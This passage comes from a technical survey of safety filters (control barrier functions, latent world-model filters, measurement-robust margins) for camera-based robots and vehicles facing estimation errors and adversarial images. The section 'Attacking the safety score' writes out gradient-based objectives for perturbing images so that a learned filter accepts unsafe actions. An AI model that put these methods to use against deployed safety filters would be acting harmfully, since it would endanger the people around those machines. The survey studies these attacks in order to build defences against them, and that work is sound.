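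Requiring more slack does not always let the controller tolerate a larger error in the estimate. Nanayakkara and colleagues show that a controller with slack of at least c‖L_g h(x)‖ at every state keeps the safe set invariant as long as δ ≤ c/L_k. But a larger c can make the controller react more sharply to small changes in the estimate, which increases L_k and may even shrink the tolerated error.

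With the extra terms in the barrier condition, larger errors weaken the guarantee instead of removing it. The machine may leave the original safe set but stays in a larger one, h(x) ≥ −ξ, where ξ depends on the size of the error. For example, if the wall machine overestimates its distance by 0.5 metres, it stays in the set x ≥ −0.5. This guarantee is useful only if the designer left some space between the edge of the safe set and the real danger, which is not the case when the edge is a wall.

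### Three guarantees that share a vocabulary

Papers use words such as "robust", "certified" and "perturbation" for at least three different guarantees.

- **Certified robustness of one prediction** means that ‖q(y + Δ) − q(y)‖ ≤ r for every Δ within the pixel bound, at a particular image y. For a classifier, it means that the label doesn't change.
- **Invariance under disturbed dynamics** means that the state stays in the safe set when x_{t+1} = f(x_t, k(x_t)) + w_t, for every disturbance w_t up to a stated size.
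- **Invariance under disturbed observations** means that the state stays in the safe set when x_{t+1} = f(x_t, k(x_t + e_t)), for every estimation error e_t up to a stated size.

A certified prediction doesn't cover the machine's motion. The machine at the wall still ends up past it, even with a correct proof that an attacker can shift the distance estimate by at most 0.5 metres. The certificate also applies only to the images that someone checked, and an attack may move the machine to places where its camera captures other images.

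The difference between disturbed dynamics and disturbed observations is easier to miss, because both can push the machine in the same direction. Suppose a wind pushes the wall machine towards the wall at 0.5 m/s, but the filter receives the true distance. With α(h) = h, the machine comes to rest 50 centimetres past the wall, as it did with the false estimate. With α(h) = 5h, the wind moves it only 10 centimetres past, because the filter responds more strongly to the true distance. The false estimate still moves it 50 centimetres past, because stronger feedback cannot correct an error in its own input.

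Lin and colleagues therefore use separate variables for the two kinds of error, one for a disturbance in the dynamics and one for an error in the estimator's output. Their verification method searches for the worst combination of both over time.

A guarantee for disturbed dynamics can cover small observation errors, since a wrong action changes the next state by a limited amount. If the next state changes by at most L_u per unit of action, an estimation error of size δ has the same effect as a disturbance of at most L_u L_k δ. In the taxiing loop, a false offset of 12 metres acts like a gust that turns the aircraft by 0.9 degrees between two images. This conversion requires bounds on L_k and on the estimation error under attack, and certificates for disturbed dynamics usually provide neither bound.

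### Robust neural Lyapunov-barrier certificates

The 2026 work by Wang and colleagues is a good example of a guarantee for disturbed dynamics. Their controllers have to reach a goal while avoiding an unsafe region. A Lyapunov function, which decreases as a system approaches its goal, can prove that the system gets there. They combine it with a barrier in a single neural network V, which has to satisfy these conditions:

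1. V is at most β at every initial state.
2. V is at least some value larger than β at every unsafe state.
3. V falls by at least a margin m at every step until the system reaches the goal.

A system that starts with V at or below β can never enter the unsafe region, where V is higher. Since V has a lower limit, it cannot fall forever, so the system must eventually reach the goal.

The robust version changes the third condition to require that V fall by at least m for every next state within a distance r of the one the equations predict. If V has the Lipschitz constant L_V, moving the next state by r raises V by at most L_V r. An ordinary certificate with margin m is therefore also robust for any r below m/L_V, which is slack divided by sensitivity, as in the calculation for pixels.

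Wang and colleagues compare three ways to train for this. The first uses projected gradient descent to search for the worst next state within the radius and penalises V if it doesn't fall enough there. The second requires V to fall by an additional L_V r at every sample. The third limits L_V itself, using the product of the layers' largest stretching factors as an upper bound. All three also retrain on a verifier's counterexamples, as SEEV does.

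The test systems were an inverted pendulum, which has two state variables, and a docking task with four. The certified bound in the table is the largest r that the verifier could prove. The success rates are for disturbances that an attacker chose to make V as large as possible. A run succeeded if the system reached the goal within 200 steps without entering the unsafe region, so some failures may be delays rather than safety violations.

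| Training | Pendulum, certified bound | Pendulum, success at 0.01 | Docking, certified bound | Docking, success at 0.03 | Docking, success at 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.0015 | 39% | 0.0094 | 41% | 34% |
| Search for worst next state | 0.0078 | 89% | 0.0131 | 51% | 17% |
| Additional margin | 0.0033 | 69% | 0.0156 | 100% | 86% |
| Limit on L_V | 0.0084 | 70% | 0.0172 | 100% | 83% |

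The paper reports a largest gain of 4.6 times in the certified bound. But the increase from 0.0015 to 0.0084 is 460 percent, so the new bound is 5.6 times the old one. The paper also highlights a 2.4-times gain in success rate, from 41 to 100 percent on the docking task at 0.03. The rise from 34 to 86 percent at 0.05 is slightly larger, at about 2.5 times.

Searching for the worst next state worked best on the pendulum at 0.01, but it did worse than ordinary training on the docking task at 0.05. Wang and colleagues attribute this to adversarial training's known tendency to generalise poorly to disturbances larger than those used in training. Random disturbances were again a weak test, since every controller, including the ordinary ones, succeeded in every run at a size of 0.05.

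The results also show that Lipschitz constants can give very conservative bounds. For the pendulum, the margin m was 0.005 and the limit on L_V was 3, so m/L_V guarantees a radius of only about 0.0012 after converting between the two distance measures. The verifier analyzed the network directly and proved a radius seven times as large. Analyzing an estimator directly might likewise prove a larger pixel bound than the calculation with L_q.

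However, these certificates give no direct guarantee when the camera is attacked. The paper mentions sensor noise as one reason the next state may differ from the prediction, but in its definitions the disturbance changes the true state, which the controller then receives correctly. Wang and colleagues leave perturbed observations to future work, and neither of their tasks uses images.

### Barrier certificates for poisoned training data

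Barrier certificates also appear in research on data poisoning, in which an attacker alters the examples that a network learns from. In that research, the system whose state has to remain safe is the training process, so the certificates do not solve the problem for vision-based controllers, even though both problems involve attacks on neural networks and share many terms.

*Robustness Certificates for Neural Networks against Adversarial Attacks* (Taheri, Sabanayagam and colleagues, 2025) treats training as a dynamical system whose state is all the network's parameters and whose steps are the training updates. A set of parameters is unsafe if the attack has reduced the network's test accuracy by more than a chosen amount. The barrier is a second neural network that takes the parameters as its input. If it satisfies the usual barrier conditions, training cannot end with unsafe parameters.

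Nobody has a simple formula for how poisoned data affects millions of parameters, so Taheri and colleagues train the barrier on thousands of poisoned training runs and test it on new ones. For a network that recognises handwritten digits, they certify an accuracy of 90 percent when an attacker may change every training image by up to 0.13 per pixel. With 99.99 percent confidence, this certificate fails in at most 0.5 percent of cases. The largest change that met the accuracy target in their sampled runs was 0.14.

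The 0.5 percent refers to poisoning runs drawn at random. As with sampled barrier conditions, it doesn't limit an attacker who searches for the exceptions, although the paper describes its guarantee as covering the worst case. In *Probabilistic Robustness Certificates against Adversarial Attacks*, Taheri and Zamani extend the method to training that is itself random, for instance in the order of the training examples. Their guarantee is also probabilistic.

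Taheri and colleagues also apply their method to images that an attacker changes after training, but here too they certify a classifier's accuracy over a whole test set. An estimator could have high average accuracy and still be wrong on a few dozen consecutive images, and those errors could steer an aircraft off a runway.

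## Barrier functions that take images as input

Some designs evaluate the barrier on the image y, or on features that a network computes from it, instead of on a state estimate. Researchers usually choose this approach for reasons other than robustness to attack. Tong, Dawson and Fan (2022), in *Enforcing safety for vision-based controllers via Control Barrier Functions*, wanted a barrier that still works after an obstacle has moved. A barrier over positions can keep treating the obstacle's old location as dangerous and its new one as safe, while an image usually shows the obstacle's current distance. Other researchers want to prevent failures that are hard to express in positions and speeds, such as a robot spilling the contents of a bag.

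A barrier condition concerns the next moment. For a loop that runs in steps, a common version is

h(y_{t+1}) ≥ λ h(y_t),

where λ is a constant between 0 and 1. With λ = 0.5, h may lose at most half its value in one step. The filter has to check this before the machine moves, when the next image doesn't exist yet. For an action u, that image would be p(f(x_t, u)), and nobody has a formula for the camera function p. The designs differ mainly in how they get around this.

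### Rendering the next view

A neural radiance field is a network that learns a three-dimensional scene from example images. It gives a density and a colour for each point in space, from which a renderer can compute what a camera would see from a new position. Tong and colleagues use radiance fields in a filter for a robot whose camera records depth as well as colour:

1. A mapping system uses the latest image to update the radiance fields and to estimate the robot's position.
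2. The equations of motion predict where the proposed action would take the robot.
3. The radiance fields render the depth image that the camera would record there.
4. The filter accepts the action if the barrier condition holds. Otherwise it tries random actions near the proposed one, ten at a time.

Under the sign convention used so far, the barrier h is the smallest depth in the image minus a required clearance. The barrier itself needs no training, but the radiance fields are pre-trained and keep training on the robot's images.

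In a simulated room, the robot started 2.5 metres from a wall with a constant command to drive into it at 1 m/s. The filter ran ten times per second, with a required clearance of 10 centimetres and λ = 0.5. At 30 centimetres from the wall, h is 0.2, and a step of 10 centimetres halves it, which is allowed. At 20 centimetres, the same step would reduce h to zero, so the filter has to intervene. In the experiment, the filter intervened once the robot was within 25 centimetres of the wall, and the robot stopped smoothly. With required clearances of 10, 50 and 90 centimetres, the smallest distance to the wall in each run closely matched the requirement.

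The guarantee assumes that the rendered depth equals the real depth. Tong and colleagues ignore errors in the reconstructed scene, which they acknowledge may affect safety. A barrier based on a learned scene can fail badly, as one of their comparisons shows. When they based h on the density at the robot's position instead of the rendered depth, the robot reached the wall while h still classified its position as safe, because the density near the walls wasn't especially high.

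This design still uses a position estimate, and if that estimate is wrong, the filter renders the view from the wrong place. The experiments include no perturbed images, adversarial or natural.

*Pre-Trained Vision Models as Perception Backbones for Safety Filters in Autonomous Driving* (Yang and Sibai, 2024) describes a related method called V-CBF, which divides the image into safe and unsafe regions and uses a generative network to compute how the divided image changes as the robot moves.

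### A barrier layer inside a driving network

*Differentiable Control Barrier Functions for Vision-based End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2022) puts the filter inside the network. The final layer, BarrierNet, solves the quadratic program and outputs the car's acceleration and steering rate. The solution is differentiable, so the training error can pass back through this layer and adjust the rest of the network.

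The network's earlier layers infer the car's offset, its heading error and the relative position of an obstacle. The barrier layer applies the known equations of motion to these values, so the network does not predict the next image. The network is trained end to end, but it still contains a state estimate x̂.

Since the steering command does not appear in the ordinary barrier condition for lane keeping, Xiao and colleagues apply the condition twice. In its simplest form, they define

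ψ(x) = ḣ(x) + p₁ h(x)

and require

ψ̇(x) + p₂ ψ(x) ≥ 0.

The second inequality keeps ψ from becoming negative, which keeps h from becoming negative. It contains the steering rate, so the controller can enforce it through steering. The network computes the positive multipliers p₁ and p₂ from the image. Larger values let the car come closer to an obstacle before the layer intervenes.

The training data came from about two hours of real driving. A simulator that re-renders recorded drives added obstacles and new viewpoints, for a total of about 400,000 images. A conventional controller with access to the true state supplied the correct actions. The table shows obstacle avoidance results in the same simulator.

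| Network | Crash rate | Smallest clearance |
|---|---|---|
| No barrier layer | 53% | 0.43 m |
| Barrier layer, inferred state | 28% | 0.55 m |
| Barrier layer, true state | 3% | 0.61 m |

The barrier layer roughly halved the crash rate, and replacing the inferred state with the true one removed about nine tenths of the remaining crashes. The guarantee therefore depends on the accuracy of the inferred state, even with the non-adversarial images used here. The crash rate rose most sharply with errors in the obstacle's sideways position, which determines whether the car should pass on the left or the right.

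Xiao and colleagues also drove a full-size car on a snowy test road, with mostly virtual obstacles. Sunlight on the ice made the road's edges hard to recognise, even for people. The drives are a useful test of robustness to natural disturbances, but the results are qualitative and there was no adversarial test.

An attacker could target the multipliers as well as the inferred state. Any fixed positive multiplier keeps the proof valid in theory, but a very large one could delay the intervention until the car can no longer steer hard enough.

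### Filters on pretrained vision models

Yang and Sibai replaced the interpretable state with a feature vector in which no coordinate represents a position or speed. They used four vision models pretrained on large image collections and kept their parameters fixed. A small trainable network combined the features from six cameras with the previous features and action to produce the vector, which the filter treats as the state.

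The laws of motion for such a vector are unknown, so Yang and Sibai tried three training methods. The in-distribution barrier function method learns a model of how actions change the features and uses it to train a barrier. SABLAS does much the same but corrects for differences between the learned and actual motion. The separating-hyperplane method learns a vector a and a number b for each feature vector and accepts an action u if a · u ≥ b, without predicting how the features will change.

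The data were simulated accidents and accident-free drives from a public dataset. Yang and Sibai labelled everything after the moment of collision as unsafe. For the five frames before it, they labelled the actions as unsafe but the states as safe. The table gives the results for VC-1, a vision model trained on robotics data. The last column gives the chance that the filter ranks a random safe action above a random unsafe one, so guessing would score 50 percent.

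| Training method | Safe actions accepted | Unsafe actions rejected | Correct ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| In-distribution barrier | 92% | 45% | 83% |
| SABLAS | 87% | 54% | 70% |
| Separating hyperplane | 27% | 92% | 69% |

None of these would make a good safety filter. Two missed about half of the unsafe actions, and the third rejected nearly three quarters of the safe ones. For the two barrier methods, Yang and Sibai found that the proposed action barely affected whether the barrier condition held, because L_f h + α(h) was much larger than L_g h · u in the earlier inequality. They suspect the cause is the dataset, which contains only one action for each recorded situation.

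The researchers evaluated the filters on recordings, so no filter ever steered a car. They also point out that neither the learned motion nor the barrier conditions come with a guarantee. *Learning Vision-Based Neural Network Controllers with Semi-Probabilistic Safety Guarantees* (Ma, Wu and colleagues, 2025) similarly argues that image-based barriers in general give yes-or-no answers about proposed actions without proving anything about the controller.

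### Safety values inside a world model

A world model is a network that learns how observations change in response to actions. Its encoder E compresses the image into a list of numbers z, called the latent state. A second part predicts the next latent state from z and an action, so the model predicts a much shorter description instead of a whole image.

Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025), in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, build a safety filter from a world model as follows:

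1. They train the world model on recorded images and actions.
2. People or a simulator label the images that show a failure, and a classifier ℓ(z) learns to be negative for these.
3. Reinforcement learning inside the world model approximates V(z) = min(ℓ(z), max over u of V(z′)), where z′ is the predicted next latent state. This is the Hamilton–Jacobi recursion with z in place of x.
4. When the robot is running, the filter predicts where the proposed action leads. If V there is above a threshold τ, the robot carries out the action. Otherwise a learned backup policy takes over.

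The first test used a simulated car with one obstacle, where which states were safe could be calculated on a grid. The world model learned from 2,000 drives with random actions. The resulting filter wrongly classified 0.3 percent of states as safe and 2.1 percent as unsafe. For a filter with access to the true state, these error rates were 1.1 and 0.8 percent. From 250 starting positions where a collision was avoidable, the image-based backup policy avoided it in 240 cases and the true-state policy in 246.

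In a second simulation, a robot had to lift a block from between two others without knocking them over. Over 50 runs, the filter reduced the failure rate from 36 to 20 percent. In a further test, a physical arm picked up an open bag of sweets, using a world model trained on 1,300 recordings, 150 of which showed spills. A deliberately unsafe policy often spilled about 85 percent of the sweets. With the filter, all but one of the spills were under 5 percent.

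Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy report that the filter also worked with unfamiliar bag colours and backgrounds, which are natural changes. They caution that even a perfectly computed V would give an assurance only with respect to the data used to train the world model and the classifier.

Switching to a backup policy can prevent a spill, but it can also stop the robot from finishing its task. *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (Nakamura, Bishop and colleagues, 2025) therefore turns the value function into a barrier that corrects the action more gently. A learned function Q(z, u) gives the safety value after action u, so the filter can score an action without running the world model. The filter scored 7,600 candidate actions in about 10 milliseconds.

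This required a smoother classifier. An ordinary one gives almost every safe state a high score and then drops suddenly at the failure, so until the last moment all actions look equally safe. Nakamura, Bishop and colleagues prove that

L_V ≤ L_ℓ · max(1, (1 − γ)/(1 − γL_f)),

where L_V, L_ℓ and L_f are the Lipschitz constants of the value function, the classifier and the dynamics, and γ is a discount factor. The result requires γL_f < 1. With γ = 0.99, two nearby states may then move apart by at most about 1 percent per step. To make ℓ smoother, they penalise steep gradients on the lines between safe and failed examples. In a simulated driving task this cut the average largest one-step change in ℓ from 1.2 to 0.17.

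They then repeated the task with the bag of sweets, with 60 trials per method.

| Filter | Spilled | Stalled | Succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62% | 0% | 38% |
| Switch to backup policy | 0% | 62% | 38% |
| Barrier, ordinary classifier | 0% | 62% | 38% |
| Barrier, smooth classifier | 0% | 20% | 80% |

The system spilled nothing in 60 trials, but its true spill rate could still be as high as about 5 percent. Nakamura, Bishop and colleagues state that the system's learned parts rule out formal safety guarantees. They did not test it on adversarial images.

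All latent filters depend on what the encoder keeps. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (2026) reviews evidence that an encoder trained only to predict the next latent state can discard unstable parts of the motion or keep features that are irrelevant to control. If a safe and an unsafe situation produce the same latent state z, no function of z can separate them. Some researchers therefore include the safety labels in the world model's training or train a separate encoder on them.

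### Attacking the safety score

An attacker who wants to deceive a state-based filter has to choose a false state. With an image-based barrier, the attacker can simply maximise the safety score:

J(Δ) = V(E(y + Δ)).

Every part of this formula is a neural network, so projected gradient descent applies directly. If the controller would be unsafe without its filter, as the unfiltered sweet-picking policy was in 62 percent of trials, raising the score may be all the attacker needs to do. If it would be safe, the attacker also has to change its action. One possible objective is

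J(Δ) = Q_c(x, π(y + Δ)) + c · Q(E(y + Δ), π(y + Δ)),

where c is a positive weight. The first term is the predicted harm in the true state, and the second is how safe the action looks to the filter. In the bag experiments the policy and the filter received the same camera images, so a single perturbation would reach both.

An attacker could also lower the score, which would trigger the backup policy when nothing is wrong and could at least stop the robot from working. The backup policy also reads the perturbed latent state, so its actions may be unsafe.

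The radiance-field filter has a different weakness. It can become less cautious when a false depth reading makes the wall look closer. If one depth pixel in the current image falsely reads zero while the scene model stays correct, then with the settings above, h(y_t) falls to −0.1 and the condition for the next image weakens to h ≥ −0.05. The filter would then let the robot come within 5 centimetres of the wall instead of 10.

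A limited literature search found no experiment that optimises an image perturbation against the score of a vision-based barrier, so how well these attacks work is unknown. The closest result found is *Stealthy Deactivation of Safety Filters* (2024), which attacks filters based on control barrier functions by injecting false sensor measurements. These shift the state estimate towards the middle of the safe set, so the filter accepts unsafe actions. *Not an Accident* (2026) reports that attackers can also exploit weaknesses in existing safety filters to cause collisions involving humanoid robots.

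A direct test would not be difficult, because the correct safety value of every state is known for the simulated car. A researcher could perturb the images from unsafe states and count how many receive a safe score.

### Thresholds, ensembles and uncertainty

Raising the threshold τ gives some protection, much as slack does in a state-based barrier. If changing every pixel by at most ε can change the score by at most Sε, no perturbation with ε ≤ τ/S can raise a negative score above τ. Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy used a τ of 0.3 on the physical arm. If S were 50, the value assumed earlier for the wall machine's estimator, that threshold would protect against changes of up to about 1.5 grey levels per pixel, provided that the score is right for the unperturbed image.

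A designer could instead calibrate τ on held-out images, for example so that only 1 percent of unsafe ones pass. But that percentage would not hold for images an attacker has optimised. A stricter threshold can also keep the robot from finishing its task. In the block-lifting task, tightening the risk limit of a competing filter reduced failures only from 28 to 22 percent, while the share of unfinished runs rose from 4 to 70 percent.

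The smoother classifier could help by reducing S, but S also depends on how much the encoder's output changes with the pixels, and the theorem covers only the step from latent state to score. The gradient penalty applies between examples from the training data, and a perturbed image may produce a latent state far from all of them. Smoothness could even help an attacker, because an ordinary classifier's score is nearly flat and provides little gradient for an attack to use.

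*Learning Ensembles of Vision-based Safety Control Filters* (2024) combines several filters built on pretrained vision models. If an action is allowed only when every filter classifies it as safe, an attacker needs a single image that causes all of them to accept an unsafe action. The added difficulty depends on whether the vision models make different mistakes. The patches that Lu and colleagues optimised transferred mainly between related robot policies, so an ensemble of unrelated models seems more promising than several versions of one model.

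Other methods try to detect when the world model is unreliable. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (2025) gives an example in which the model predicts a robot's movement into a dangerous region. As soon as the situation no longer resembles the training data, the robot's predicted position jumps to a safe place. The value function is then based on an escape that doesn't exist. Missing data can also make a filter too cautious. When Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy left right turns out of the training data for their simulated car, the filter classified states as unsafe if only a right turn could prevent a collision.

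In-distribution barrier functions, originally meant for this problem, treat states unlike the training data as unsafe. *When World Models Lie* (2026) also addresses safety analysis when a world model's predictions are wrong. Such methods might catch a crude attack that produces strange latent states. But the uncertainty measure is usually computed from the same perturbed image, so an attacker can add a penalty for high uncertainty to the attack objective J and search for a perturbation that looks both safe and familiar.

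Giving up the state estimate also makes the damage harder to measure. A filter that keeps an estimate, such as GUARDIAN by Rober and colleagues, can account for error in it, but a latent state has no true value to measure error against. Engineers can check a latent state's safety score only in situations they already know to be safe or unsafe.

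## Barrier conditions with a margin for perception error

The standard filter fails under attack because it checks the barrier condition only at the estimated state. If the estimation error never exceeds δ, the true state lies within δ of the estimate. If the filter chooses an action that satisfies the condition at every state within that distance, the condition also holds at the true state.

### One action for every compatible state

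Dean and colleagues start from this worst-case form. Call a state x compatible with the estimate if ‖x − x̂‖ ≤ δ. The filter needs a single action u for which

L_f h(x) + L_g h(x) u + α(h(x)) ≥ 0 at every compatible x.

The same action must be safe in every state compatible with the perception output, because the filter can't determine which of these states the machine is in.

For the machine at the wall, the condition u ≥ −x must hold for every distance x between x̂ − δ and x̂ + δ. It is strictest at the shortest distance, x̂ − δ, so the filter only has to check u ≥ −(x̂ − δ).

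In most systems, the worst-case state depends on the action. Each compatible state puts one linear constraint on u, and there are infinitely many such states. To test even one action, the filter would have to minimise the left side over all these states, and the left side can have many local minima, especially if h is a neural network. Dean and colleagues therefore replace the worst-case form with a stricter condition that a computer can check quickly.

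### The measurement-robust condition

Let c(x, u) stand for the left side of the worst-case inequality. Its value at the true state can differ from its value at the estimate by at most

|c(x, u) − c(x̂, u)| ≤ δ(L₁ + L₂ + L₃‖u‖).

The three Lipschitz constants have the following meanings:

- L₁ limits how quickly L_f h, the rate at which h changes without control, varies with the state.
- L₂ limits how quickly α(h(x)), the permitted rate of decrease, varies with the state.
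- L₃ limits how quickly L_g h, the effect of an action on h, varies with the state.

Subtracting this largest possible difference at the estimate gives the measurement-robust condition:

L_f h(x̂) + L_g h(x̂) u − δ(L₁ + L₂ + L₃‖u‖) ≥ −α(h(x̂)).

The function h is a measurement-robust control barrier function if, at every estimate that can occur, some action strictly satisfies the condition. Any locally Lipschitz controller that satisfies the condition then keeps the original safe set invariant for every error up to δ, including errors chosen by an attacker.

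The term with ‖u‖ penalises strong actions, which are risky when the filter cannot tell which side of an obstacle a robot is on. Where ‖L_g h(x̂)‖ ≤ δL₃, a stronger action costs at least as much margin as it gains, so the machine has to be safe there without any control. With unlimited actions, the condition can therefore be met at an estimate exactly when

δ < max{ ‖L_g h(x̂)‖ / L₃ , (L_f h(x̂) + α(h(x̂))) / (L₁ + L₂) }.

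As before, the filter picks the action closest to the one proposed. But the norm of u turns the quadratic program into a second-order cone program, whose constraints can bound the length of a vector by a linear expression. The problem is still convex, so standard solvers can solve it while the machine is running. Designers often let the program violate the constraint for a large penalty so that it always returns an action, but that action may no longer be safe.

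The measurement-robust filter, with δ = 0.2, kept the Segway in its safe set in both simulations where the standard filter had failed. This is encouraging, but the theorem doesn't strictly cover the run with the camera-based estimator, because the largest error in that run was 0.201, slightly above the assumed bound. Dean and colleagues also estimated the Lipschitz constants from slopes between neighbouring grid points, which could miss steeper slopes in between.

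### A margin designed without an error bound

Nanayakkara and colleagues take a different route. They treat a wrong estimate as an error in the action, so the margin in their robust control barrier function depends only on ‖L_g h‖:

L_f h(x̂) + L_g h(x̂) u + α(h(x̂)) ≥ ρ(‖L_g h(x̂)‖).

A typical choice is ρ(s) = γ₁s + γ₂s², where the designer picks the positive numbers γ₁ and γ₂. Neither δ nor any Lipschitz constant appears, and the filter remains a quadratic program.

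Let η be the largest error in the action that an estimation error of δ can cause. The linear term compensates for action errors up to γ₁, so the original safe set stays invariant if η ≤ γ₁. For larger errors, the part that remains uncompensated is

ηs − γ₁s − γ₂s² ≤ (η − γ₁)² / (4γ₂),

whatever the value of s. The quadratic term thus limits how far h can fall, and the machine stays in a larger set h(x) ≥ −ξ. With α(h) = h, ξ is the right side of this inequality. Some earlier filters used only the linear term, which guarantees nothing beyond its threshold. Others used only the quadratic term, which in general protects only a larger set even when the error is small.

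The added term vanishes where L_g h = 0, so the condition is no stricter at states where an action cannot influence h. Every control barrier function is therefore also a robust one if actions are unlimited, but limits on the actions may make the stronger condition impossible to meet. Nanayakkara and colleagues suggest starting with small values of γ₁ and γ₂ and raising them until the margin is large enough or the actions reach their limits.

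Large values also hurt performance in normal operation. In the corridor simulation with deliberately misleading estimates, γ₁ = γ₂ = 2 kept the robot safe at an error level of 0.1, but the robot stayed close to the centre of the corridor and did not follow its planned path.

According to the paper's introduction, the motion stays bounded at any level of uncertainty. The main theorem is weaker because above a certain δ it does not guarantee that the motion stays even within a larger set. A corollary removes this limit, but only if a single Lipschitz constant holds for the controller over all states.

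### The wall with both margins

For the wall machine, h(x) = x and α(h) = h, so L₁ = 0, L₂ = 1 and L₃ = 0. With δ = 0.5 metres, the measurement-robust filter requires

u ≥ −x̂ + 0.5.

The machine comes to rest when the estimated distance is half a metre, so its true distance is between 0 and 1 metre, depending on the error. If the estimate is half a metre too high, the machine moves as it would if the standard filter were given the true distance, and approaches the wall without reaching it.

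The robust filter uses γ₁ = 0.2 and γ₂ = 0.1. Since L_g h = 1 everywhere, the total margin is 0.3 and the filter requires u ≥ −x̂ + 0.3. The table shows where the machine comes to rest with a constant error.

| Filter | Estimate 0.5 m too low | Correct estimate | Estimate 0.5 m too high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.5 m before the wall | at the wall | 0.5 m past the wall |
| Measurement-robust, δ = 0.5 m | 1 m before | 0.5 m before | at the wall |
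| Robust, total margin 0.3 | 0.8 m before | 0.3 m before | 0.2 m past |

The formula for the larger set gives ξ = (0.5 − 0.2)² / 0.4 = 0.225, which guarantees that the machine goes at most 22.5 centimetres past the wall, close to the actual overshoot of 20. The machine still hits the wall, but at 0.2 m/s instead of 0.5. The measurement-robust filter can stop the machine a metre away from the wall, which is a problem if it has to pick up something next to the wall.

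In this example the two filters differ only in the size of the margin. With a total margin of 0.5, the robust filter would be identical to the measurement-robust one. But the designer has to know δ and account for α to choose that value. With α(h) = 5h, L₂ rises to 5, so the measurement-robust margin grows automatically and the resting points stay the same. The robust filter with a margin of 0.3 would then let the machine come to rest 44 centimetres past the wall.

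### Existence and protection

A system that Nanayakkara, Ames and Tabuada (2026), in *A Recursive CBF Framework for Safety under State Uncertainty*, use as an example shows a larger difference. A machine on a line has to stay between −1 and 1. Its motion is ẋ = x + u, so without control it drifts outwards, faster the further it is from the centre. With h(x) = 1 − x² and α(h) = h, the barrier condition becomes

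1 − 3x² − 2xu ≥ 0.

Suppose the estimate is 0 and δ is 0.6. If the machine is at 0.6, the condition requires u to be at most about −0.07. If it is at −0.6, u has to be at least about 0.07, so no action meets both requirements. The worst-case condition can be met for every estimate only if δ is at most 0.577.

With the smallest Lipschitz constants valid on the safe set, L₁ = 4, L₂ = 2 and L₃ = 2, a measurement-robust barrier exists only if δ is below about 0.155. The Lipschitz approximation thus reduces the tolerable error by almost three quarters compared with the exact condition.

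A robust barrier exists for this system regardless of δ. With γ₁ = γ₂ = 1 and a controller that otherwise does nothing, the theorem guarantees that the machine stays in the original safe set for errors up to about 0.12, less than the measurement-robust limit. But the filter actually keeps the machine between −1 and 1 for errors up to about 0.62. At x = 1 the machine drifts outwards at one unit per second, so the filter has to command u ≤ −1 there, and it does so for every estimate above 0.378. The worst-case condition allows less error than this because it also restricts how fast h may fall inside the set, while invariance depends only on the behaviour at its edge.

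In their 2025 paper, Nanayakkara and colleagues raise the serious objection that a measurement-robust barrier may not exist. They also note that the method offers no inherent guarantee if the designer assumes too small a δ in order to make the barrier exist.

But the existence of a robust barrier is a limited advantage, because the designer still needs δ to determine whether the barrier protects the original set or only a larger one. A measurement-robust barrier, where one exists, protects the original set against a stated δ.

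Nanayakkara and colleagues also compare the two filters in a simulation that starts slightly outside the safe set. With large errors, the state grew without bound under the measurement-robust filter and stayed bounded under the robust one. This is an advantage if a gust of wind can push a machine out of its safe set. The measurement-robust filter's guarantee covers only states inside the set, so the result doesn't contradict that guarantee.

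### Adjusting the margin during operation

A constant margin has to be large enough for the worst moment, so it is too large most of the time. Daş, Nanayakkara and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Navigation under State Uncertainty*, choose new values of γ₁ and γ₂ at every control step:

1. They sample states within δ of the current estimate, 100 of them in the simulation.
2. For each candidate pair of values, they compute the filter's action at every sampled state and record the largest difference from its action at the estimate.
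3. They pick the pair that enlarges the protected set the least.

This version of the filter uses δ while running, unlike the original robust filter. The value comes from visual-inertial odometry, which estimates the robot's position from camera images and motion sensors, along with the uncertainty of that estimate. Daş and colleagues base δ on the region that should contain the true position with 95 percent confidence.

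In a test of the method, a tracked robot drove around two obstacles on a raised platform. With the adjusted margin, the robot stayed safe and spent 16.6 seconds away from its planned path. With fixed values of γ₁ = 1.0 and γ₂ = 0.2, it also stayed safe but braked earlier and spent 35.8 seconds off the path. Without a margin, it drove off the platform and tipped over after 24 seconds.

Another version made the margin depend on h alone, so that it was small deep inside the safe set and larger near its edge. It was safe in simulation but violated the safety limits on the real robot, where the uncertainty changed over time. A margin that adjusts to the current uncertainty therefore seems worth the extra computation, which took about 13 milliseconds per step on the robot's computer.

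The method's guarantee is weaker than the underlying theorem's, because 100 samples can miss the state at which the action differs most. The 95 percent region also excludes some errors by design. If errors at different steps were independent, the true position would be outside the region an average of 2.5 times per second at the robot's 50 steps per second. Odometry errors build up gradually, so the true position would probably stay outside the region for longer periods instead. An attacker would try to cause such a period, and the reported region might not grow enough to cover the error.

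### Avoiding states without a safe action

A filter can satisfy the worst-case condition for a while and still steer the system into a state where no action satisfies it. Nanayakkara and colleagues (2026) show this with a two-variable system that must stay outside an ellipse. The estimate of each variable can be off by up to 0.5, which is too much for a measurement-robust barrier to exist. They used a method by Tan and colleagues that finds an action for the exact set of states compatible with the estimate, without Lipschitz constants. From several starting points, the system still entered a region where no such action existed.

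The conflict arises where L_g h can be positive at some compatible states and negative at others, so that some need a positive action and others a negative one. If L_g h is positive at all of them, a sufficiently large positive action is safe for every one. The recursive framework therefore adds a second barrier,

h₂(x) = L_g h(x) − c,

where c is a small positive constant. Keeping h₂(x) ≥ 0 keeps the sign of L_g h known.

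The second barrier needs its own condition on u. In this example L_g h₂ = 2 at every state, so a sufficiently large positive action satisfies that condition. Both conditions set only lower limits on u, so the filter can meet both by using the higher one. If L_g h₂ also changed sign, the designer would add a third barrier to control it, and so on. In a simulation with random errors within the same bound and c = 0.1, the state avoided both the ellipse and the region without a safe action.

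This works for errors of any size, but only on part of the original safe set. The machine must stay on one side of the line where L_g h = 0. In the simulation, the true starting state determined which side, so a real machine would have to know its starting state accurately enough to identify the correct side. The required action can also grow in proportion to 1/c, and the theory assumes a single unbounded input.

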